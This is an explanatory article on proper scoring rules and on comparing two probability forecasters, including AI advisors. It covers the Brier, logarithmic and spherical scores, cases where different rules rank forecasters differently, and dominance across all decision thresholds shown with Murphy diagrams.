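# Comparing two forecasters when no accuracy measure certifies one as better

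## What is a probability forecast, and how is it scored?

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% that a forecaster assigns to an event before anyone knows whether it will happen. The forecaster may be a person, a group, a statistical model or an AI system. Forecast evaluation is the branch of statistics for judging these forecasts once the outcomes are known. Much of it grew out of weather forecasting, where the same office issues a chance of rain every day and learns a day later whether it rained.

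Suppose a company asks two AI advisors (AI systems whose forecasts people use to make decisions) the same forty questions, such as whether a certain supplier will go bankrupt before the end of next year or whether a port strike will last more than a week. One advisor gives the bankruptcy a 12% chance and the other gives it 8%, and their other forecasts differ by similar amounts. The company has to rely on one of them. It can wait to see what happens and then count up which advisor did better, but it needs a rule for scoring the forecasts, and some natural rules give bad answers.

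### Forecasts and outcomes

Nobody can check a forecast that leaves the event or its probability vague. The forecasting tournaments that psychologist Philip Tetlock has run since the 1980s require explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes within well-defined time frames. Newspaper commentary mostly avoids these. According to Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, people who read "could" or "might" in isolation take the words to mean anything from about 10% to about 85%, so almost no outcome could count against a columnist's warning that something might happen.

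A question is settled once its outcome is known. For each settled question, a paired record lists the probabilities that two forecasters gave and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes the standard comparison, which uses such a record. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives a small real example, with the Washington Nationals' chances of winning each game of the 2019 baseball World Series according to the statistics site FiveThirtyEight and to betting odds.

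| Game | FiveThirtyEight | Betting odds | Nationals won? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.9% | 34.9% | Yes (1) |
| 2 | 41.0% | 37.7% | Yes (1) |
| 3 | 52.7% | 41.0% | No (0) |
| 4 | 58.7% | 50.7% | No (0) |
| 5 | 37.3% | 33.7% | No (0) |
| 6 | 40.5% | 37.4% | Yes (1) |
| 7 | 48.5% | 43.1% | Yes (1) |

The Nationals won the first game although both forecasters thought they were more likely to lose. That does not make either forecast wrong, since events with a probability of 37.9% happen more than one time in three. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the example of a judge who assigns a 70% probability to a proposition that turns out to be false. That one result does not show that the judgment was wrong, but if the judge gave 70% to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 were true, something would clearly be wrong. Only forecasts of exactly 0%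 or 100% can be proved wrong by a single outcome, which is one reason statisticians advise against making them.

An evaluator also cannot look up the true probability of game 1 and see who came closer. MacKay (2025), a mathematician who took part in his department's football prediction tournaments, writes in his introduction to the topic, *Who has the best probabilities?*, that nobody can ever know the true probabilities. On the subjective view that Lichtenstein and colleagues adopt, a probability expresses someone's degree of belief, so no correct figure exists to be found. On either view, the evaluator has only the stated numbers and the outcomes.

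### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The evaluator averages the penalties over all the questions, and the forecaster with the lower average scores better. The best-known rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. For game 1, FiveThirtyEight's penalty is (1 − 0.379)² = 0.386, and the betting odds' is (1 − 0.349)² = 0.424. Over all seven games, the averages are 0.302 for FiveThirtyEight and 0.295 for the odds, so the odds score slightly better.

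Both forecasters did worse than someone who said 50% before every game, who would have scored 0.25. They also did worse than an imaginary Nationals fan whom Choe and Ramdas add to their table, who gives the team between 60% and 80% every time and scores 0.274. Seven games are far too few to rank forecasters. Over 25,165 major-league games from 2010 to 2019, however, Choe and Ramdas found that the betting odds scored better than FiveThirtyEight on average.

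The two forecasters must also have answered the same questions. MacKay compares a place where it rains on half of all days with one where it rains on one day in ten. A forecaster who knows only the local frequency of rain, and states it every morning, will average a Brier score of 0.25 in the wet place and 0.09 in the dry one, a difference due entirely to the weather. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard review of the subject, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) accordingly call scores directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Meteorologists have tried to correct for difficulty by measuring each score against that of a simple reference forecast, but the corrected scores can give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. MacKay concludes that no fair comparison across different sets of events exists. An advisor to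 the company who was free to skip the hard questions could therefore get a lower average score without being better at forecasting.

### Why the rule must be proper

Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that verification schemes were corrupting forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he observed that a forecaster who knows the scheme may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to analyse the weather, and so end up "playing the system". The remedy is a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other probability has a higher expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery trace the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968, and the idea at least as far back as the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

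The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and states *q*. If the event happens the penalty is (1 − *q*)², and if it does not the penalty is *q*². The forecaster therefore expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p* = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term *p*(1 − *p*) does not depend on what the forecaster says. The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so stating *p* is the one best choice. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) proves this by setting the derivative to zero. Stating a probability ten percentage points away from *p* adds only 0.01 to the expected score.

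Absolute error, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, is not a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and states a probability of *q* expects an absolute error of 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q* = 0.7 − 0.4*q*, which is lowest when *q* is 100%.

| Stated by someone who believes 70% | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
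| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of an online course book on forecasting, Zhang and Ding show the same flaw in a scheme that gives forecasters points equal to the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. Under this scheme, a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely earns the most points on average by reporting 100%.

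An improper rule misranks even forecasters who report what they believe, so the choice of measure also matters when judging a statistical model that isn't built to game its score. Suppose 70 of 100 events happen, and one honest forecaster gives 70% every time while another gives 100%. The overconfident forecaster does better on absolute error, averaging 0.30 to the other's 0.42, but worse on the Brier score, 0.30 to 0.21.

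A proper scoring rule can stop encouraging honest forecasts when there is a prize for winning. In a winner-takes-all contest, a player in second place near the end does well to gamble on extreme forecasts, while the leader may prefer cautious ones. MacKay admits that when he was leading his department's 2010 World Cup tournament with a few games left, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead. They turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the player in second place had been submitting throughout.

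### Three standard rules

Infinitely many scoring rules are proper. Besides the Brier score, the most common in the literature are the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and the spherical score, which is that probability divided by a quantity that depends on the whole forecast. The table shows the score of a single 80% forecast under each of these. Here *p* is the probability of the event, *y* is the outcome (1 or 0), and *s* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so *s* is 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it does not.

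| Rule | Penalty | 80%, event happens | 80%, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (*p* − *y*)² | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Logarithmic | −ln *s* | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Spherical | 1 − *s* / √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) | 0.03 | 0.76 |

The rows use different units, so the fact that 1.61 is larger than 0.64 is not meaningful. The substantive difference is how the scores treat extreme mistakes. The Brier and spherical penalties never exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. MacKay's department switched to the logarithmic score after 2014, and players who put 100% on one outcome towards the end finished infinitely far behind. MacKay finds this less unreasonable than it sounds, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome also can't keep playing.

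The share of correct calls counts a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. This measure is also proper, but not strictly proper, because it gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same score.

Scoring conventions vary, so published figures should be compared with care. Gneiting and Raftery, Choe and Ramdas, and MacKay all define their scores so that higher is better. Brier's original formula adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", which makes every score twice what it would be on the scale used here. The ten sample forecasts in his paper score 0.19, which is 0.095 on this scale.

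### From a probability to a decision

The company asked about bankruptcy because it is deciding whether to sign a contract with a backup supplier for 10 (in thousands of dollars, say). If it does not sign and the supplier it relies on fails, it loses 100. Signing costs 10 whatever happens, while not signing costs, on average, 100 times the probability of bankruptcy. The company should therefore sign when that probability is above 10/100, or 10%, which is its decision threshold. Weather economists call this the cost-loss model, and *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces it back to Ångström in 1922. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, use the same ratio of one to ten, and their examples of users include a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. The model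 assumes that precautions prevent the whole loss and that someone can put a number on that loss, including any human suffering.

At a threshold of 10%, the advisor that gives 12% tells the company to sign and the advisor that gives 8% tells it not to. If the company faces 100 such decisions, with the same two forecasts each time, and 12 of the suppliers fail, following the 12% advisor costs 1,000 in contracts and following the 8% advisor costs 1,200 in losses. Yet their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.1056 and 0.1072. If the advisors instead say 60% and 90%, and 90 of the 100 suppliers fail, their Brier scores are far apart, at 0.18 and 0.09, but the company signs every contract and pays 1,000 whichever advisor it follows. The difference between two forecasts affects a user only when the user's threshold lies between them. A user who pays 75 to avoid a loss of 100 has a threshold of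 75%, so the choice of advisor would matter in the second case but not in the first.

### Three ways to end up without a winner

Scoring two forecasters on the same events with a proper scoring rule may still not show which one is better, and this can happen for separate reasons.

In the long run, no forecaster scores better under any proper rule than one who states the true probabilities. But real forecasters are imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite amount of data. Roughly speaking, the rules differ in how much weight they give to users with different thresholds. Scoring more questions will not remove such a disagreement, but knowing a particular user's threshold may remove it for that user.

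The sample may be too small to show which forecaster is better. If one forecaster gives a 50% chance of heads on every toss of a fair coin and another gives 60%, the first is right. But the second gets the lower, and therefore better, Brier score whenever more than 55% of the tosses land heads. MacKay calculates that this happens about 16% of the time over 100 tosses and 2% of the time over 400. More questions would reduce this risk, if the evaluator can get them.

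Every formula above contains the outcome, so a forecast can't be scored until its question is settled. Some questions take decades to settle. Others never do, such as whether a supplier would have failed without the emergency loan it received. Tetlock gives the example of whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the Milky Way, for which he would commit only to a probability between 0.0001 and 0.9999. Two advisors could differ by 90 percentage points on that question, and no scoring rule could currently rank their forecasts.

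## Why do good accuracy measures rank forecasters differently?

Two forecasters, A and B, answer the same 100 yes/no questions, and 10 of the events happen. A gives 10% every time. B gives 50% on 14 questions, where 7 of the events happen, and 0.01% on the other 86, where 3 happen. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper, but they rank A and B in opposite orders.

| | A | B | Better score |
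|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.065 | B |
| Logarithmic score | 0.325 | 0.373 | A |

B picked out 14 questions on which the event happened half the time, while A gave every question the same 10% forecast. But B was far too sure about the other 86, putting each event at 0.01% when three of them (3.5%) happened. Under the logarithmic score, each of those three events adds 9.21 to B's penalty, and together they account for 74% of the total. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a single event never exceeds 1. B even has a slightly better Brier score than A on those 86 questions, because 0.01% is closer to 3.5% than 10% is.

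If B had given 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the Brier score would still be 0.065, but the logarithmic score would fall to 0.305 and B would win on both measures. So the disagreement depends on how much it matters whether a forecaster says one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, which varies from user to user.

### Scores as sums over users

A user with a decision threshold of *t* takes a precaution when the forecast is above *t*. If the loss it would prevent is 1, the precaution costs *t*. The elementary score counts only the extra cost compared with acting on perfect foresight. A user who acts when nothing happens wastes *t*. A user who fails to act when the event happens loses an extra 1 − *t*, the loss minus the price of the precaution. In the other two cases the extra cost is 0. The elementary score at threshold *t* is the average of these extra costs over all the questions.

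Suppose the 100 questions are about whether each of 100 suppliers will go bankrupt, and a company can pay 10 for a backup contract that avoids a loss of 100 if that supplier fails. A forecasts 10% for every supplier, which is exactly the threshold at which a contract becomes worth buying, so the company pays 1,000 in total whether it signs every contract or none. If it follows B, it pays 140 for 14 contracts and loses 300 on three bankruptcies it did not expect, for a total of 440. If each contract cost only 1, the company would pay 100 by following A and signing them all, but 314 by following B.

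| Threshold *t* | A's elementary score | B's elementary score | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | 0.9*t* | 0.9*t* | Equal |
| 0.01% to 3.5% | 0.9*t* | 0.03 + 0.04*t* | A |
| 3.5% to 10% | 0.9*t* | 0.03 + 0.04*t* | B |
| 10% to 50% | 0.1(1 − *t*) | 0.03 + 0.04*t* | B |
| Above 50% | 0.1(1 − *t*) | 0.1(1 − *t*) | Equal |

Apart from some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for yes/no events is a weighted sum of these elementary scores:

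score = ∫₀¹ *w*(*t*) × (elementary score at *t*) d*t*,

where the weight *w*(*t*) is never negative. This is the mixture representation, which Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, trace to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and Schervish in 1989.

Any such sum is proper. A user who believes that the event has probability *p* expects to lose (1 − *p*)*t* by acting and *p*(1 − *t*) by not acting, so acting has the smaller expected loss exactly when *p* is above *t*. A forecaster who believes and states *p* therefore leads every user to the decision with the smallest expected loss by the forecaster's own beliefs, whatever the user's threshold. No other statement can lower the expected total, however the users are weighted. It is harder to prove the other half of the theorem, that there are no other proper rules.

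The weights determine the rule. If the event happens after a forecast of *p*, every user whose threshold *t* is *p* or higher loses 1 − *t*. With a constant weight of 2, those losses add up to (1 − *p*)² over thresholds from *p* to 1, which is the Brier penalty. With a weight of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), the factor 1 − *t* cancels and the sum is −ln *p*, the logarithmic penalty. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, also gives the spherical score's weight, which is largest at 50%. The table shows each rule's weights as multiples of its own weight at 50%.

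| Threshold | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 1 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 250 | 0.35 |

Applying the weights to A and B shows where the two verdicts come from.

| Thresholds | Effect on the Brier scores | Effect on the logarithmic scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 3.5% | A gains 0.001 | A gains 0.146 |
| 3.5% to 50% | B gains 0.026 | B gains 0.098 |
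| Total | B leads by 0.025 | A leads by 0.048 |

Both rules add up the same costs to the same users. A's lead on the logarithmic score depends on users with thresholds below 0.1%, whose possible loss is more than a thousand times the price of the precaution. Without those users, A's gain shrinks from 0.146 to 0.078, and B wins under the logarithmic weights too.

### How often the order changes in practice

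For decades, the usual view was that the choice of scoring rule hardly matters. Bickel (2007) reviews the early evidence in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*. In 1971, Winkler asked people to forecast American football results and found that the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores ranked them similarly when he averaged over several tasks. Staël von Holstein had reached the same conclusion in 1970 from two experiments. In one, 72 people assigned probabilities to five ranges of stock prices over ten sessions. In the other, 30 people forecast the weather using three to eight categories.

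The usual summary of such results is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rules put everyone in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Averaged over the sessions, the correlation between the Brier and logarithmic rankings was 0.864 for the stock prices and 0.876 for the weather. Both correlations are high, but Bickel noticed that some individuals' positions in the two rankings still differed by up to half the length of the ranking.

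Bickel added data from a graduate course at Stanford University, where students take a 15-question multiple-choice exam by giving a probability to each of the four answers to a question. Over five years and 1,030 students, the correlation between the two rankings by total score was 0.991. But the course graded the exam with the logarithmic score, and students who know they can lose infinitely many points by giving 0% to the correct answer have good reason to avoid extreme forecasts. This may partly explain why the rankings were so similar.

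Bickel's simulations also include questions with only two possible answers, and the rules agreed perfectly on these because each question was scored separately. On a single yes/no question, whoever gave the higher probability to what happened gets the better score under every strictly proper rule. Disagreements like the one over A and B appear only when an evaluator adds up scores from several questions, because the rules differ in how many small successes make up for one large mistake.

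In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (2013), Merkle and Steyvers tested a much wider range of rules on yes/no questions about world events. Their data came from a website where members of the public chose which questions to forecast, so few people answered the same ones. The largest useful overlap was 10 people who all answered the same 21 questions. The correlation between their Brier and logarithmic rankings was only 0.15. One forecaster, who often gave extreme probabilities and was sometimes wrong, ranked third on the Brier score and last on the logarithmic score.

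| Study | Forecasters and questions | Correlation of Brier and logarithmic rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Staël von Holstein, stock prices | 72 people, five categories | 0.864 |
| Staël von Holstein, weather | 30 people, three to eight categories | 0.876 |
| Bickel | 1,030 students, four answers | 0.991 |
| Merkle and Steyvers | 10 people, two outcomes | 0.15 |

A correlation among ten people can easily be far off, and Merkle and Steyvers warn that the rankings might change less in a larger group. In their other test, they counted how many of 624 people did worse than the average of everyone's forecasts, a common way of showing the wisdom of crowds. On the Brier score, the average scored better than 519 of them, or 83%. Under another strictly proper rule, which puts most of its weight on low thresholds, it scored better than only 333, or 53%.

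This was because most questions asked whether the status quo would change, and the average forecast was good at predicting that it would not. Individuals more often gave change a substantial probability, so they avoided heavy penalties when it happened. The rule that largely removed the average's advantage is unusual in that it gives forecasts of 70% and 100% almost the same score. The average still beat just over 80% of people under the logarithmic score. The Brier and logarithmic scores therefore both ranked the crowd's average above most individuals, although they ranked the ten individuals very differently.

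### When all proper rules agree

The economist Andrew Patton (2019) proves in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that all proper rules rank two forecasters in the same order in the long run if three conditions hold. One forecaster must know everything the other knows and more, which is called having "nested" information. Both must use correctly specified models, meaning that the form of the model fits the way the events really arise. The models must also be free of estimation error, which comes from fitting a model to limited data. If any condition fails, the order may depend on the rule.

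A and B don't meet the condition on correct models. B has more information than A, who knows only how common the events are, but B turned that information into the wrong probability on 86 questions. If B had given those questions 3.5%, the rate at which the events happened, B's scores would have been 0.064 and 0.227, and B would have done at least as well as A under every proper rule.

Patton gives an example in which two forecasters' information is not nested, meaning that each knows something the other doesn't. They predict a number that depends on two unrelated causes. One forecaster can see an ordinary fluctuation that moves the number up or down by 1. The other cannot see this fluctuation but knows when a crisis is coming, which happens 5% of the time and lowers the number by 5. Both make the best possible use of what they know. Which one scores better depends on whether the measure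 puts more weight on low values or high ones. Because this example is about forecasting a quantity, it uses measures that reward stating the true average in place of proper rules, but Patton also proves the corresponding result for probability forecasts.

Estimation error can reverse a ranking even when one model is correct. Patton compared a correct forecasting model with a simpler one that left out three useful terms, fitting both to 36 months of simulated data. The correct model did better on squared error. The simpler model did better under measures that differed more from squared error, because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

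Real forecasts show the same pattern. On squared error, inflation forecasts by the US Federal Reserve's staff beat those in a survey of professional forecasters, which in turn beat those in a survey of consumers. The order changed under measures that penalise overestimates and underestimates unequally. Patton advises telling forecasters in advance exactly which measure the evaluator will use. Forecasters need to know this unless their model is perfect, because an imperfect model forces them to choose which errors to accept.

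Two AI advisors from different companies will usually violate all three conditions. Their makers train them on different collections of text, so neither advisor has all the information the other has, and no one thinks either is a perfect model of world events.

### One language model trained on five rules

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, each with a different proper rule as the reward. They used reinforcement learning, which makes responses with higher rewards more likely. Everything else in the set-up was the same, including the 7,076 training questions, which came from news events. They then tested each copy on 965 new questions.

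Two of the five rules come from the beta family, which lets an evaluator choose where to put the weight. One puts most of its weight on low thresholds and the other near 50%. The table gives the results, and lower scores are better.

| Rule used in training | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.5132 |
| Beta, low thresholds | 0.1677 | 0.5223 |
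| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 |
| Beta, thresholds near 50% | 0.1731 | 0.5536 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 |

The models trained on the Brier score and the logarithmic score each have the best score on the measure they were trained on. Otherwise the two columns give the same order. The gap between the top two is tiny, and when Turtel and colleagues repeated these two training runs with three random starting points each, small differences in overall score changed with the starting point.

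The models still differed across the repeats in the kinds of error they made. Turtel and colleagues estimated how much of each model's improvement came from lower bias (probabilities that are too high or too low overall), better information about the outcomes, and less noise (random variation in the forecasts). The Brier-trained model improved mainly through better information and hardly at all through less noise. The model trained on the logarithmic score had the least noise of the five. Turtel and colleagues suggest that low noise matters most to a user who acts on a single forecast, since averaging many forecasts can remove much of the noise.

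All five rules reward a perfect forecaster for the same answers, but they reward imperfect forecasts differently, and the models remain imperfect throughout their 200 training steps. The evidence for the other three rules is weaker because the group trained each of those models only once. The models also wrote responses of very different lengths, so they used different amounts of computing power.

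During training, Turtel and colleagues limited all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, a common precaution to keep the calculations stable. The same limit would have raised B's 0.01% forecasts to 0.1% and reversed the order of A and B on the logarithmic score.

### Is one of the rules correct?

If one proper rule were the true measure of accuracy, disagreements between rules would not matter much, since an evaluator could ignore the other rules. According to Douven's *Scoring in Context*, most theorists who have argued for a single rule chose either the logarithmic score or the Brier score.

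The best-known argument for the logarithmic score is that it is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to what happened. Douven illustrates this with three colleagues who forecast which of three candidates will become president of their university. All of them give the eventual winner, Charlotte, 40%. David and Emma each give one loser 10% and the other 50%, while Frank gives each loser 30%. All three get a logarithmic score of 0.92. On the Brier score, averaged over the candidates, Frank does better, with 0.18 against 0.21 for the others. Supporters of the logarithmic score see no reason to reward Frank for how he divided his probability between the losing candidates. Bickel adds that under a rule that is not local, a student can give the right answer a higher probability than a classmate does and still get a worse score, which students are likely to find unfair.

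When there are more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only proper rule that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what happened. With two outcomes, every rule is local because the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no", so locality cannot be used to decide between forecasters A and B. Douven rejects locality even for several outcomes, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. If the three possibilities are exam grades and the student gets a C, a forecaster who put 50% on a B seems to have done better than one who put 50% on an A. Both the logarithmic score and the Brier score rate the two equally.

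A stronger argument for the logarithmic score does apply to yes/no questions. If the questions are independent, a forecaster's logarithmic penalties add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. A's total is 32.5 and B's is 37.3, so A gave the 100 outcomes about 126 times the probability that B did. Someone who began with no preference between A and B and updated by Bayes' theorem would now favour A by about 126 to 1. Bickel, citing earlier work by Winkler, calls the logarithmic score the only rule consistent with this way of weighing experts.

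But the calculation shows which forecaster's probabilities are more likely to be the true ones, assuming that one set is, and neither is plausible here. A's forecasts don't distinguish the 14 questions from the rest, and B's would make three surprises among 86 questions almost impossible. A company choosing an advisor may care less about which of two wrong models is more probable than about which one leads to cheaper decisions, and at a threshold of 10% that is B's.

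The main argument for the Brier score is its symmetry. In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten proved that, apart from changes of scale, it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. First, the order of the possible outcomes must not affect the score. Second, adding an outcome to which the forecaster gives 0% must not change the score. Third, the rule must be strictly proper. Fourth, compared with stating the truth, stating *q* when the truth is *p* must raise the expected penalty by as much as stating *p* when the truth is *q*.

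The logarithmic score satisfies the other three axioms but not the symmetry axiom. Suppose one forecaster says 10% when the true probability is 1%, and another says 1% when it is 10%. Each error adds 0.0081 to the expected Brier score, but on the logarithmic score, overstating the risk adds 0.071 and understating it adds 0.144. Selten considered the logarithmic score too sensitive to small differences between probabilities in some cases. But people who have to guard against rare disasters may think understating a risk is the worse mistake. Adopting the symmetry axiom means assuming they are wrong, or that their reasons have nothing to do with accuracy.

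Many philosophers hold the second view. In accuracy-first epistemology, practical use aside, only accuracy makes one set of beliefs better than another. Levinstein reports that the most popular position among these philosophers is that a single measure is correct, usually the Brier score, and names Rosenkrantz, Leitgeb and Pettigrew among its defenders. If inaccuracy is a distance between belief and truth, it is natural to require symmetry, since the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

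Levinstein objects that the idea of distance alone does not lead to the Brier score. Two of the most common measures of distance, straight-line distance and the absolute error discussed earlier, are improper. Absolute error can even favour the worse of two forecasters whatever happens. Suppose someone will draw one ball at random from an urn with a red, a green and a blue ball. Whichever ball comes up, a forecaster who gives each colour 0% has a total error of 1, while a forecaster who correctly gives each colour one third has a total error of 4/3. To exclude these measures, defenders of the Brier score must require a measure to be proper, and Levinstein doubts that this requirement follows from the idea of accuracy alone.

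Other conditions on good rules have met similar objections. In 1979 and 1983, Friedman proposed that a rule should reward forecasts for being close to the forecaster's real belief, in a precise sense that the Brier and spherical scores satisfy. He suspected that the logarithmic score does not. Nau replied in 1985 that the condition adds little beyond a kind of consistency among comparisons that is itself hard to justify. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) studies the requirement that any forecast that rates the right answer most likely should outscore any forecast that rates a wrong answer most likely. The Brier and logarithmic scores fail this test, but only when there are three or more possible answers. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (Navas, 2026) describes a setting in which all suitable measures rank forecasters alike. This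 setting requires at least three categories and outcomes that are themselves proportions, such as the shares of a budget, so it does not cover yes/no events.

The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1971 that any reason to choose among proper rules must come from the ways real forecasters fall short of the ideal. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, followed this up by comparing errors of equal size. If the true probability is 70% and two forecasters say 60% and 80%, their expected Brier scores are the same. With lower scores being better, the cautious forecaster does better on the logarithmic score (0.632 against 0.639) and the confident one does better on the spherical score (0.248 against 0.251). These differences don't establish which kind of error is worse, and Machete suggests that the answer may depend on the decision the forecast is for.

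Levinstein bases the choice of accuracy measure entirely on the decisions that the forecast will inform. People who do not yet know which decisions those are can still judge how likely they are to face each decision threshold and how much would be at stake. Multiplying the two gives a weight for every threshold, and by the mixture representation those weights define a proper rule. Someone who expects to face all thresholds equally often, with equal stakes, should use the Brier score. Levinstein illustrates a different case with the chance that his house will burn down within a year. The difference between 1% and 0.01% affects how much he would pay for insurance, so his weights should rise steeply as the probability falls towards zero, as the logarithmic weights do. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million would not change anything he did, so his weights should fall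 again at probabilities that small.

On this view, neither A nor B is more accurate in general. The argument assumes that people want to minimise their expected losses and can say roughly which decisions they will face. Philosophers who value accuracy for its own sake reject this starting point. Merkle and Steyvers point out that nobody can state the losses when many people use the same forecasts for different purposes. They suggest settling only how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed event. In their data, rules that shared this ratio gave similar rankings as long as neither mistake was more than about four times as bad as the other. At more extreme ratios, the rankings still varied with the rule. Users with such ratios are the reason that accuracy measures rank A and B differently. When the users' losses are unknown, an evaluator can still compare the elementary scores at every threshold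 before choosing weights.

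## When is one forecaster better on every accuracy measure?

One forecaster dominates another if its average score is at least as good under every proper scoring rule. Ehm and colleagues use this definition, which allows for ties. When one forecaster dominates, nobody has to decide which rule is correct, because no proper rule ranks the other higher. Users also do at least as well on average by following the dominant forecaster, whatever their decision threshold.

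Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B has the better Brier score and A has the better logarithmic score. One such reversal rules out dominance in both directions. Proving dominance is harder, because there are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and a forecaster who wins under all the best-known ones might lose under another.

### From every rule to every threshold

Every proper rule for yes/no events is a weighted sum of the elementary scores, and the weights are never negative. If one forecaster's elementary score is no higher than another's at every threshold, the first forecaster's weighted sum can't be higher either, so the first forecaster does at least as well under every proper rule.

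The converse is also true, because the elementary score at a single threshold is a proper rule that puts all its weight on one kind of user. A forecaster with a higher elementary score than the other at any threshold therefore loses under at least one proper rule and cannot dominate. Like the share of correct calls, that rule is not strictly proper. But an evaluator can make it strictly proper by adding weight at every other threshold, small enough not to change which forecaster scores better. Considering only strictly proper rules would therefore not make dominance easier to achieve.

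### Checking a record

Although there are infinitely many thresholds between 0% and 100%, a real record requires only a few comparisons. Two forecasts for the same question lead a user to different decisions only if the user's threshold lies between them. No decision changes as the threshold moves from one stated probability to the next, so each forecaster's elementary score follows a straight line between them. If one line is no higher than the other at both ends, it is no higher anywhere in between.

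Ehm and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The evaluator compares the two forecasters' average elementary scores at every probability that either forecaster stated. The evaluator also compares them just below each one (the limit from the left), because decisions change at the stated probabilities and the scores can jump there. If one forecaster's score is never higher than the other's, that forecaster dominates. Below the lowest stated probability and above the highest, both forecasters lead to the same decisions, so their scores tie.

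A and B stated only three different probabilities between them, so six comparisons are enough.

| Threshold | A's elementary score | B's elementary score | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 0.01% | 0.00009 | 0.00009 | Equal |
| 0.01% | 0.00009 | 0.03000 | A |
| Just below 10% | 0.090 | 0.034 | B |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.034 | B |
| Just below 50% | 0.050 | 0.050 | Equal |
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.050 | Equal |

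A Murphy diagram plots the elementary score against every possible threshold. Ehm and colleagues named it after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who drew similar plots in 1977. A's curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.09 at a threshold of 10%, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 100%. B's curve matches A's up to a threshold of 0.01%, then jumps to 0.03, because above that threshold B's users take no precautions on the 86 questions and miss three events. It then climbs slowly to 0.05 at a threshold of 50%, where it rejoins A's curve and follows it down to 0.

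The curves cross where 0.9*t* = 0.03 + 0.04*t*, which gives *t* = 0.03/0.86, or about 3.5%. This equals the rate at which events happened on the 86 questions (3 out of 86). At thresholds between 0.01% and 10%, both forecasters' users take precautions on the other 14 questions, but only A's users take them on these 86. The curves therefore cross at the event rate for the 86, because precautions are worth taking only for users whose threshold is below the rate at which the events happen.

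The area under each curve is half the Brier score, 0.045 for A and 0.0325 for B. B's curve can have a smaller area and still be higher than A's at some thresholds, so a single score cannot establish dominance. Nor can two scores. If B had said 0.1% instead of 0.01%, B would have won on both the Brier and the logarithmic score, but the curves would still have crossed at 3.5%, and A would still have been the better choice for a user with a threshold of 1%.

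### Dominance in real forecasts

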